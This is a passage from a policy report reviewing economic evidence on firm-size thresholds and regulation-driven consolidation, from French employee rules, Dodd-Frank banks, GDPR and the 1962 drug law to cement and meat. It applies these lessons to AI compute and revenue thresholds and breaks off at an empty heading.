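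A threshold can also affect much larger firms by slowing their earlier growth. From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms with more than €50,500 of capital depreciation a year paid a payroll tax about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that level. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, used records of all Finnish firms from 1996 to 2016 to study what happened when the government abolished the threshold. They estimate that the threshold had reduced the number of firms above it by 18%, with a shortfall even among firms at more than eight times the threshold.

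The reason is that a firm that holds back this year starts next year smaller. Suppose that 10% of small firms become large each year and 10% of large firms become small, so that half of all firms are large in the long run. If a threshold deters one in five of the small firms that would have grown, the share of large firms settles at:

8 ÷ (8 + 10) ≈ 44%

A standard difference-in-differences comparison found that a tax on Finnish firms above a size threshold had almost no effect on employment, because it counted firms that the tax had kept below the threshold as unaffected. After correcting this, Jysmä and colleagues found that the tax had reduced employment, capital and value added at the affected firms by about 10%.

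### Staying small in France, or appearing to

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, and collective dismissals become more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Its main estimates come from manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000.

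The number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size: 12% did so from one year to the next, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below the threshold were unusually productive for their size, as one would expect if some efficient firms were limiting their growth to stay under it. They also made more use of inputs that the law didn't count, investing more per worker and having their staff work about 1,710 hours a year, compared with an expected 1,650.

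To estimate the cost, Garicano and colleagues used the fact that firm sizes normally follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by a constant proportion each time size doubles. In France, the curve has a peak at 49, a dip up to about 59, and then continues at a lower level than before. They infer from this shape that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, less a fixed amount equal to 0.94 of a worker's yearly wage. Hiring the 50th employee therefore adds a yearly cost of:

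50 × 0.023 − 0.94 ≈ 0.21 of a worker's wage

The main estimate is that the rules reduce French output by 3.4%. It assumes that wages can fall only 70% as far as they would in a free labour market, so some workers lose their jobs. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP, almost all of it from the cost of compliance and only 0.02% of GDP from firms being the wrong size. Workers lose most in these estimates, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and don't have to comply with the rules.

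The same peak is compatible with a much smaller loss. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) models the rules as a one-off cost of about a year's salary when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a 0.04% payroll tax. In this model, removing the rules would raise output per worker by just under 0.3%. Garicano and colleagues object that firms still cluster at 49 employees even when they have been above the threshold before and so have already paid any one-off cost. The objection is reasonable, but the tenfold gap between the two estimates of the national loss shows how much they depend on the model.

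The peak may be largely due to firms under-reporting their workforce. The tax records contain the number of employees that each firm declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated this number from social security records of individual workers, using the same definition as the tax form, and the peak disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

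Under-reporting worked because the legal headcount was hard to calculate, outsiders could usually see only the declared number, and a false entry on the tax form carried little risk. The share of firms that had a works council or were trying to elect one jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared workforce passed 49, so many firms above the threshold still did not comply.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, partly because France employed 2,190 inspectors. They also found a jump at 50, though a weaker one, in a count based on social security data. The rebuilt figures are better evidence on this point, because false reports become more common exactly where firms start to benefit from them. The longer working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), concludes that the threshold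 may have had only limited effects on growth. Firms evidently disliked the duties enough to misreport their size to avoid them, but the estimate of 3.4% of GDP assumes that firms really stayed small and that those above the threshold obeyed the law.

### Slowing down, then merging, in American banking

Bank assets are harder to misstate, since banks file detailed accounts with their regulators every quarter. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed new duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including yearly stress tests, supervision by a new consumer protection agency and a cap on debit-card fees. Banks with at least $50 billion also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to plan for an orderly closure if they failed.

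Many banks responded to the Dodd–Frank Act's size thresholds by slowing their growth. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest rates on loans. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that 15% of the banks in its sample (25 of 167) crossed $10 billion in assets before the act but only 7% (16 of 217) afterwards. Too few banks were near $50 billion or $250 billion for a similar test.

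Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, compared how banks near the $10 billion threshold changed after the act with how banks of other sizes did. As banks approached the threshold, they took in new deposits more slowly, bought fewer securities and earned a lower return on their assets. Unlike Bouwman and colleagues, Ballew and colleagues found no change in small-business lending or loan rates. They point out that the earlier study used syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly and which are concentrated among the largest banks.

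For most banks, the slowdown was temporary. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The 93 may include banks that were already far larger when the act passed, which would exaggerate how readily banks crossed the threshold. But Ballew and colleagues also found that banks often crossed it by buying another bank, which took them well past $10 billion in one step.

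According to Treasury News Network, Nicoletti told Knowledge@Wharton that merging in this way spreads the fixed cost of compliance over more assets. *Bright Lines*, a policy brief by Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew on the same research, reports that banks approaching $10 billion bought larger targets and paid more for them than similar banks had before Dodd-Frank. The targets were also riskier, so a rule meant to make banks safer may have encouraged some risky purchases.

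This evidence is weaker than the evidence that banks slowed down. When Ballew and colleagues compared each bank only with itself over time, the estimated effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Their sample had only 25 acquisitions around the $50 billion threshold and four around $250 billion, so the finding applies only to the $10 billion threshold. Banks also merge for many other reasons. Marsh and Jacobs, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that mergers were the main source of individual banks' asset growth before the pandemic, and that inflation has played a larger part since. Inflation can push a bank over a fixed dollar threshold without making it riskier.

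Changes in the law are a good test of whether the thresholds caused the bunching. Congress raised the thresholds for large banks in 2018, and regulators introduced a new system the following year. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, by Siedlarek and Wang, covers 2016 to 2023 and reports that bunching declined at the abolished $50 billion threshold and appeared below the new ones at $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks still grew past the new thresholds. In early 2025, five regional banks were within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold and six more were just below $100 billion (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

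### What compliance costs

The extent of avoidance can also reveal how much banks expect a rule to cost. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used about 40,000 quarterly records of American banks with more than $1 billion in assets. In their model, a bank that shrinks to the threshold gives up part of its profit:

share of profit lost = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

Here d is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bank's preferred size to the threshold. For a bank that would like to hold $11 billion in assets but stops at $10 billion, d is 0.095 and the loss is about 0.4% of profit. Alvero and colleagues estimate that only banks with a preferred size of up to about $11 billion chose to shrink, so crossing the threshold must cost about 0.4% of profit.

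Their exact estimates are 0.41% of yearly profit at $10 billion and another 0.11% at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, this comes to $4.16 million a year, enough to hire 52 compliance officers. The industry's own estimates of the act's cost were much higher, at 9.9% of profits in a survey by *Bank Director* magazine and 1.8% in one by the American Action Forum.

Alvero and colleagues also applied the two standard comparisons to banks' reported expenses and found almost no cost. They consider those results too low, because banks had chosen their side of the threshold and because some burdens, such as holding more capital, never appear as expenses. Two checks support their own method. It gives an estimate of zero at $20 billion and $40 billion, where the law set no threshold. After the rules were relaxed in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost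 to zero at $50 billion.

The method assumes that banks can shrink easily. If they can't, they will accept a larger regulatory cost before shrinking, and the estimate is too low. The estimate also counts only the cost to banks and leaves out any benefit from fewer bank failures. In a simulation by Alvero and colleagues, the largest banks gained market share under Dodd-Frank despite having the heaviest duties, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer new banks opened. But the total number of banks fell by only 0.18%, so the effect on competition was small.

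Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts, and requires an outside auditor to confirm the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission let companies postpone both requirements if their public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million.

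In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared small companies on either side of the $75 million float threshold in 2004, the first year of compliance. Some companies had kept their float down to avoid the rule, so Iliev used their float in 2002, before they had reason to manipulate it, to predict which ones would have to comply. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It also led companies to report earnings more cautiously, as the law intended, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. These results apply to companies near the threshold, for which a fixed audit cost is large relative to their size, and are weak evidence of the rule's effect on a company worth billions.

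In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman studied companies that stayed exempt from part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because their public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below a threshold. Compared with similar companies that had no incentive to stay below it, these companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which can reduce public float by lowering the share price. The exemption therefore discouraged growth and may have distorted the information that the act was meant to improve.

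In 2010 Congress made the exemption from the auditor's check permanent for companies with a float below $75 million. In 2020 the Commission extended it to many companies with a float of up to $700 million and yearly revenue below $100 million.

### Silicon Valley Bank and size as a measure of danger

None of these studies tests whether the firms above a threshold are the dangerous ones. Congress had little basis for choosing $50 billion as the threshold for banks. Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) explains that bank sizes increase in small steps, so no size clearly marks where a bank becomes a danger to the financial system. Even the 12-indicator score that regulators use for the largest global banks has no obvious cutoff. Size is still somewhat informative. A separate Congressional Research Service report (2017) found that larger banks tend to have more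 lines of business and hold less capital.

Under the 2018 law, the strict rules applied automatically only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. The Federal Reserve could decide which rules to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and most banks below $100 billion were exempt. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed many of the requirements for the middle group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019), supporters said the changes matched the rules to each bank's risks, while opponents feared that the added danger would outweigh savings that went mainly to the banks.

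Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had asked for a higher threshold. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, told the Senate Banking Committee in 2015 that banks like his did not pose a systemic risk. As start-ups deposited the money they had raised, the bank's assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of this money into long-term, government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, its unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as much as its equity of $16 billion.

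About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the limit of $250,000 per customer. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed it on 10 March. Its assets were still below $250 billion, but the government judged the danger to other banks serious enough to guarantee all its deposits. Signature Bank failed that weekend and First Republic failed in May. Both also had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

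In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors, but it also criticised the Federal Reserve's supervisors, who had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and been slow to make it fix the ones they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

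The review also blamed the weaker rules and the less assertive supervision that accompanied them. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have been 9% short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Supervisors would also have run a stress test sooner. Under the relaxed rules, the first was due in 2024, three years after the bank passed $100 billion.

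Others deny that the old rules would have saved the bank. They include Randal Quarles, who held Barr's post when the Federal Reserve relaxed the rules, and Barney Frank, who co-wrote Dodd-Frank and was by then a director of Signature Bank. Both had a personal stake in the question, but good arguments support their view. The stress tests of those years mostly assumed falling interest rates, so they would probably have missed the problem. Neither the old capital rules nor the new ones made banks deduct losses on bonds they planned to hold to maturity. Withdrawals made or expected within two days came to about four-fifths of all deposits, far more than the liquidity rule was designed to cover.

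Barr conceded that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, though he thought they would have made the bank more resilient. The strongest evidence for his view is the December shortfall. Under the old liquidity rule, the bank would have had to address it three months before the run, when there was still time to raise capital, though nobody can show that the bank would have succeeded.

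Whatever effect lifting the rules had, total assets were a poor measure of the bank's risk. Its accounts showed rapid growth, uninsured deposits and bond losses, none of which total assets captured. The higher threshold missed the bank, much as a compute threshold could miss a dangerous AI model. The old $50 billion threshold, also based only on size, would have covered it, but would also have covered many banks that survived 2023 without trouble. The failure is therefore evidence both that Congress set the threshold too high and that size was the wrong measure. The International Center for Law & Economics' *How Arbitrary Thresholds Distort Financial Markets* (2026) concludes more generally that asset size causes problems when regulators treat it as a proxy for harm without enough evidence.

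### What carries over to training compute

A developer chooses the training compute of each model separately, whereas a bank's assets and a firm's workforce carry over from one year to the next. The developer can keep one model just under a threshold and train the next far above it without selling assets or dismissing staff. It can also control a model's training compute more closely than a bank can control its deposits. Avoiding a threshold should therefore be easier for a developer than for a bank, and any cluster of models just below one should be tighter than the equivalent cluster of banks.

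The slow accumulation of lost growth that Jysmä and colleagues found in Finland should matter less for the same reason. A developer that limits one model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP can still train its next model with much more compute. Some of the effect could remain if the smaller model earns less and leaves the developer with a smaller budget for the next training run.

A merger combines two banks' assets, but a compute threshold applies to each model separately, so two developers whose largest models each took 6 × 10^25 FLOP do not cross the American threshold of 10^26 by merging. If two developers with frontier models each had $300 million in yearly revenue, however, merging would put them over California's $500 million revenue threshold and subject them to its heavier duties. Developers that are already covered also still have reason to spread their fixed costs. A developer that has to cross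 10^26 FLOP anyway has reason to cross by a wide margin, like a bank that passes $10 billion by buying another, because a model at 1.1 × 10^26 brings the same compute-based duties as one at 5 × 10^26.

The French evidence on misreporting applies most directly to compute thresholds. Training compute is complicated to calculate, outsiders seldom see it, and regulators have no independent technical means of checking it. French firms declared 49 employees under similar conditions. Distillation and inference compute also resemble the longer hours and extra investment at French firms, because they raise a model's capability without adding to the compute total counted under American law.

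Regulators also have reason to distrust cost estimates from the companies they regulate, since the surveys put the cost of Dodd-Frank at between 3 and 19 times what banks' behaviour implied. But that calculation will be hard to repeat for AI. Alvero and colleagues had thousands of observations, and even so the New York Fed's researchers could not test for avoidance at the higher thresholds. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has only 33 entries, and many of its compute estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to hide a cluster or create a false one. Internal plans that show why a developer chose a model's size would be more informative than the distribution of model sizes.

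Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth shows that duties triggered by a size threshold can begin too late. Its first supervisory stress test was due three years after it crossed $100 billion in assets, and the bank collapsed before then. AI developers move faster than banks, and open-weight models have matched leading closed models on some cyber tests within four to seven months. The EU's requirement to notify the Commission within two weeks suits that pace much better than California's heavier duties, which begin the year after a developer's revenue passes $500 million.

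## Industry histories: when compliance costs led to consolidation

Studies of size thresholds show how firms behave near a cutoff, but not what happens to a market when a costly rule applies to almost every firm in it. To find that out, economists have studied whole industries before and after a major law. They ask whether concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, rose because of the law or would have risen anyway. In several of the industries below, fewer new firms entered after the new rules. There is weaker evidence that the rules made a whole market permanently more concentrated.

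### Web suppliers after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies collect, share and use the personal data of people in the EU. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. The law exposed websites to considerable legal risk because the outside vendors they rely on for advertising, audience statistics, video and social media buttons receive data about each visitor.

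*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, through repeated visits that appeared to come from a user in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites had cut their use of vendors by 15%, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17%. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook.

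A vendor can gain market share in this way without gaining customers. The usual index of concentration adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Suppose four vendors supply 40, 30, 20 and 10 websites, which gives an index of 0.30. If the websites then drop 15 of these contracts, leaving the vendors with 40, 27, 13 and 5, the index rises by 16% to 0.35, although the largest vendor still has 40 customers.

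By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most. Concentration there had jumped by 25% and was still 6% above its earlier level.

The initial drop is convincing evidence that the law had an effect, because three-quarters of it happened within two days around the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so ordinary growth may have hidden a lasting effect of the law. Websites may also have become less cautious when regulators did little to enforce it, since the first fines in this industry came only at the end of 2020. The GDPR covers so many sites that Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group to separate these explanations. They also had no data on vendors' prices, so they can't tell whether the large vendors used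 their position to charge more.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large vendors because those vendors offered better products or seemed legally safer, so fixed compliance costs were probably not the main cause of the rise in concentration. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so the websites made this choice, not their users.

The pattern was different for trackers in mobile apps. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no change attributable to the law in the distribution of trackers across apps. Several small, specialised tracking companies, including AppLovin and Chartboost, had reached fairly high market shares. One suggested reason is that the public and regulators paid less attention to them than to the market leaders.

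### Apps that never appeared

The GDPR seems to have had a much larger effect on the number of apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and about a third fewer a year later. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

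Part of the apparent fall in new apps could have come from how Janßen and colleagues collected their data. They found new apps through Google's lists of similar ones, often months after launch, so a simple count would have missed many recent launches. They therefore compared only apps that they had found within the same number of quarters after launch.

New apps in Apple's store also fell by about half, so a cause specific to Google, such as a change in its policies in 2018, is unlikely. That comparison covers only new apps, so Google could still have removed some old ones for its own reasons. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These shares probably understate the effect, since developers who had left the business could not answer.

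The harm to users from losing a million apps depends on how many of those apps people would have wanted. Janßen and colleagues reason that if developers could predict success, the law would have discouraged only apps with few prospective users. If success were pure luck, the number of successful apps would fall by the same percentage as the total. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that successful new apps fell by more than 40%, almost as much as new apps overall, so the law seems to have discouraged good and bad apps almost equally. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that users will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

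These results concern entry and variety, and even the smaller store had almost two million apps. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, concludes that the GDPR increasingly disadvantages small and medium-sized firms, though some of the evidence on them is only expert opinion. One German study in the review used 13 interviews and 103 survey responses.

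### Medicines after 1962

In the early 1960s doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women had taken, caused severe birth defects. The U.S. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. The law also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over human trials and ended automatic approval when the agency did not act within 60 days. Average approval times rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

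American companies introduced 233 new drugs between 1957 and 1961 but only 76 between 1967 and 1971. In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman used the relationship between new drugs and demand for medicine before the 1962 drug amendments to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without them. He estimated about 41 a year, compared with an actual 16, and attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that this method attributes the effects of other changes to the law. Researchers may have run out of easy discoveries after the rapid progress of the 1950s. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without new rules, and advances in toxicology made proper testing more expensive.

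They used Britain as a comparison, because all of these changes affected British companies too. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but didn't require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the American law, the law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by:

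5.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.1

More detailed versions of the calculation gave factors of 1.8 to 2.3. Grabowski and colleagues consider these estimates conservative. Britain's own new rules may have slowed British companies, and the American rules may have too, since those companies also sold in the United States. Both effects would make the American law look less costly than it was.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, also used Britain as the comparison and found that FDA rules devastated the research productivity of smaller American companies. The largest companies suffered only moderate declines and apparently came out ahead, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than the rules cost them. This is the closest historical match to the theory that a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs.

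Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), measured changes in concentration. In the table, "new-drug sales" means a drug's sales in its first three full years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of new-drug sales | 24% | 25% | 49% |
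| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 27% | 24% | 26% |

The fall from 51 innovating companies to 23 is weaker evidence of concentration than it looks, because the number of new drugs fell even faster, and fewer drugs would have come from fewer companies whatever the cause. The doubling of the largest companies' share of new-drug sales is better evidence that innovation had become more concentrated, though with only 76 drugs, a few big successes could explain much of the increase. Their share of all drug sales hardly changed, probably in part because most of those sales still came from older drugs, so any effect on the whole market would have taken longer to appear.

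Large companies could also work around FDA delays by launching drugs abroad. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the drugs discovered in America and sold in Britain had reached American patients first. By 1972–74, about two-thirds had reached the United States later than Britain or not at all. Grabowski and Vernon point out that multinational companies could earn money and gain experience abroad while they waited for the FDA. A small company would have had to find a foreign partner and share the proceeds.

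Congress never repealed the requirement to prove effectiveness, but it later lowered other barriers. *Peltzman Revisited* examines changes in 2017 that made it easier to manufacture generic drugs, copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Significantly more manufacturers entered the market, and prices fell. The estimated benefit to consumers exceeded the cost of weaker incentives to invent new drugs. Because these changes concerned generics, they don't show what would happen if companies no longer had to prove that new drugs work.

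### Cement after 1990

The 1990 amendments to the U.S. Clean Air Act required cement plants to obtain operating permits and report their emissions. New plants also had to pass a rigorous environmental certification, which industry sources expected to cost $5–10 million. The government took another 12 years to finalise emission limits for the newly regulated pollutants, so in the meantime the amendments raised the cost of opening a plant but not the cost of producing cement.

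In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied American plants from 1980 to 1998. There were 15 entries before 1990 and 4 afterwards, while exits fell from 51 to 6. Ryan inferred the cost of entry from this behaviour, reasoning that if nobody built a plant despite good expected profits, entry must have been expensive. He estimated that the average cost of entry, excluding the cost of production capacity, rose by 22%, from $183 million to $223 million.

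Ryan then simulated a typical regional market with two established firms and two potential entrants. All four firms competed about two-thirds of the time under the old entry costs, but only about 40% of the time under the new ones. An established firm's profits rose by about 6%, although this estimate is imprecise. Ryan estimates that buyers and producers nationwide together lost between $0.8 billion and $3.2 billion. A regulator who counted only the cost of permits and equipment would have missed most of this loss and concluded that the rule hurt established firms.

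Entry costs rose by about $41 million, four to eight times what industry sources expected certification to cost. Delays and the risk of refusal might explain the difference, but so might anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990, because Ryan compares the industry before and after the law without an unaffected industry as a control. Growing demand probably explains some of the fall in closures, since American cement consumption rose by 28% between 1990 and 1998. But higher demand should also have attracted new plants, which makes it more surprising that so few were built.

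The four largest firms' share of the national cement market rose from 28% in 1992 to 39% in 2002, which fits Ryan's account. But it had also risen from 24% to 31% between 1977 and 1982, well before the amendments. National shares are also a poor measure of competition, because cement is so expensive to transport that producers sell most of it within 200 miles of the plant.

### Meat and a consolidation that came first

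In 1993 contaminated hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made hundreds of people ill, and four children died. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant identifies the steps at which contamination could occur, sets limits for each step and keeps records showing that it stays within them. Plants with at least 500 employees had to comply by January 1998, most smaller ones by January 1999 and the smallest by January 2000.

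Much of the cost of planning, training and record-keeping is fixed, so the burden was greatest for small plants. Many of them closed while the rule was taking effect, and these costs may have contributed.

But small plants had been closing for years, and the beef industry had already consolidated. The four largest packers slaughtered about 36% of the country's steers and heifers in 1980, 72% in 1990 and roughly 80% by the mid-1990s, before any plant had to comply with HACCP. Large plants had lower costs per animal, so companies had a strong reason to build them even without a new rule. The four largest packers' share changed little in the years after the rule took effect. HACCP may well have closed some small plants, but these handled too little beef to affect national concentration much.

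Comparing the timing of closures with the staggered deadlines is a better test of the rule's effect than counting closures. If the rule was responsible, closures should have risen above their usual rate among mid-sized plants around 1999 and among the smallest around 2000. If they rose at the same time in every size class, the cause was probably something else, such as cattle prices.

### Which firms pay most

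Each of these industries had its own rules, so none can show whether regulation in general favours large firms. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much American firms of every size spend on compliance. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, and combined the ratings with government wage data covering about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. For each firm, they added up over all occupations:

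occupation's share of the wage bill × share of its work that concerns regulation

A firm that pays 2% of its wages to full-time compliance staff, and the rest to people who spend 1% of their time on regulation, would spend just under 3% of its wages on regulatory work. The actual average was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly regulatory work is defined.

Firms with about 500 employees spent the largest share on compliance, 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest. The largest firms' share was therefore about 25% higher than the smallest firms'. Many rules exempt small firms, which explains the rise up to 500 employees. Beyond that size, firms can hire specialists and spread their cost over a larger workforce. Trebbi and colleagues found no sign that regulators' enforcement efforts contributed to the pattern.

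The method Trebbi and colleagues use leaves out firms that closed or never opened, as well as the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. They mention Ryan's cement study as a case where such omissions matter a great deal. The method also leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms may rely on more heavily.

These gaps may help explain why Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, reach a less favourable conclusion about small firms. They used a database that counts the federal regulatory restrictions on each industry over nearly five decades, and found that small firms seemed to cope worse when restrictions grew. Counting restrictions gives a minor paperwork rule the same weight as a ban, but this approach can detect small firms that disappeared. The two findings are compatible if exemptions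 keep costs low for most small firms while other rules drive some out of business.

### Benefits that a count of firms leaves out

A rule can reduce competition and still be worth having. Ryan's estimate for cement excludes the benefits of cleaner air, which was the purpose of the amendments. They were worthwhile if better health was worth more than the lost competition and the direct cost of compliance.

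In privacy, concentration can rise while harm falls. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) gives the example of a merger between two tracking companies, which increases concentration but leaves fewer companies able to follow the same person. When websites dropped 15% of their vendors, fewer companies received their visitors' data, even though Google and Facebook gained market share. Apps also became less intrusive after the GDPR, although that trend had begun earlier.

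The benefits of the 1962 drug law are harder to establish. A typical new drug's market share fell from about 0.09% before the law to 0.07% in 1967–71. It should have risen if, as the FDA argued, the number of important new drugs had held steady and only marginal ones had disappeared. Peltzman's review of expert ratings suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs had been ineffective even before 1962. However, sales and ratings are poor measures of the risk of rare disasters, and preventing another thalidomide was a large part of the law's purpose. The existing safety review had already kept thalidomide off the American market, so it is difficult to say how much protection the new requirements added.

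### Where frontier AI resembles these industries

A rule's effect on competition depends on how much of its cost is fixed, whether it exempts small firms, how much capital firms already needed to enter the industry, and whether buyers reward proven safety. The table compares the five industries with frontier AI, and its entries are rough judgements.

| Industry | Fixed share of compliance cost | Relief for small firms | Capital needed to enter before the rule | Reward from buyers for proven safety |
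|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web vendors | Moderate | Little | Low | Some; websites preferred vendors that seemed legally safe |
| Mobile apps | High for a small app | Little | Very low | Little |
| Medicines | High for each drug | None in the main requirements | Moderate, then rising fast | Some, as doctors grew more cautious |
| Cement | High, especially for new plants | Little | Very high | None; neighbours benefit, not buyers |
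| Meat | High | Later deadlines | Low for small plants, high for the most efficient | Some, from restaurant chains |
| Frontier AI | High | Extensive | Very high at the frontier, much lower behind it | Uncertain |

Frontier AI shares the high fixed cost, since safety tests and frameworks cost about the same however many users a model has. The effect on entry depends on how large this cost is relative to a newcomer's other costs. The $10 million a year assumed in earlier examples would be 14% of the cost of a $70 million training run, but only 1% of a $1 billion development budget. The 1962 amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Current American AI laws mostly require disclosure and are unlikely to raise costs by nearly as much.

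AI laws also exempt far more firms than the rules in any of the other industries did. The GDPR covered mobile app developers, whereas the developer of a small AI application will never reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If the pattern Trebbi and colleagues found holds in AI, developers just above California's revenue threshold will bear the heaviest relative burden.

Frontier AI is closest to cement in its need for capital. Few companies can afford to enter, so deterring even one could noticeably reduce competition. But high capital costs would keep the industry concentrated even without safety laws, as economies of scale did in beef. A rise in the leading developers' market share after 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the AI laws had reduced competition, unless the share rose faster than it had before or faster than in countries without such laws.

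High transport costs also protect cement plants from distant rivals, a protection AI developers lack because anyone can download an open-weight model from another continent. The established firms in Ryan's study gained because newcomers faced a cost that existing plants had avoided. The EU gives developers of older models a milder version of this advantage by allowing them extra time to comply, but it should fade quickly because developers replace their models so often.

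It is still unclear whether buyers will reward AI developers for proven safety. A shared standard could help small developers win trust, much as test results could help a small beef supplier reassure a restaurant chain. But websites worried about their own liability seem to have chosen the best-known companies, and AI customers might do the same.

The drug industry would be a much closer comparison if lawmakers required approval of AI models before release. Average approval times for drugs rose by 20 months within a few years of the 1962 law. That is far longer than open-weight models have taken to catch up on some cyber tests, so a similar delay could erase an AI developer's entire lead. A large company could sell the model in other countries while it waited, as the drug multinationals did, but a start-up with a single product might run out of money before its model was approved.

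## How AI developers have acted under the first threshold laws

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. Most of the largest developers have accepted these rules, which mostly require what they were already doing. It is much harder to tell whether the rules have changed how developers train models or who can compete with them.

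### Estimates of compliance cost

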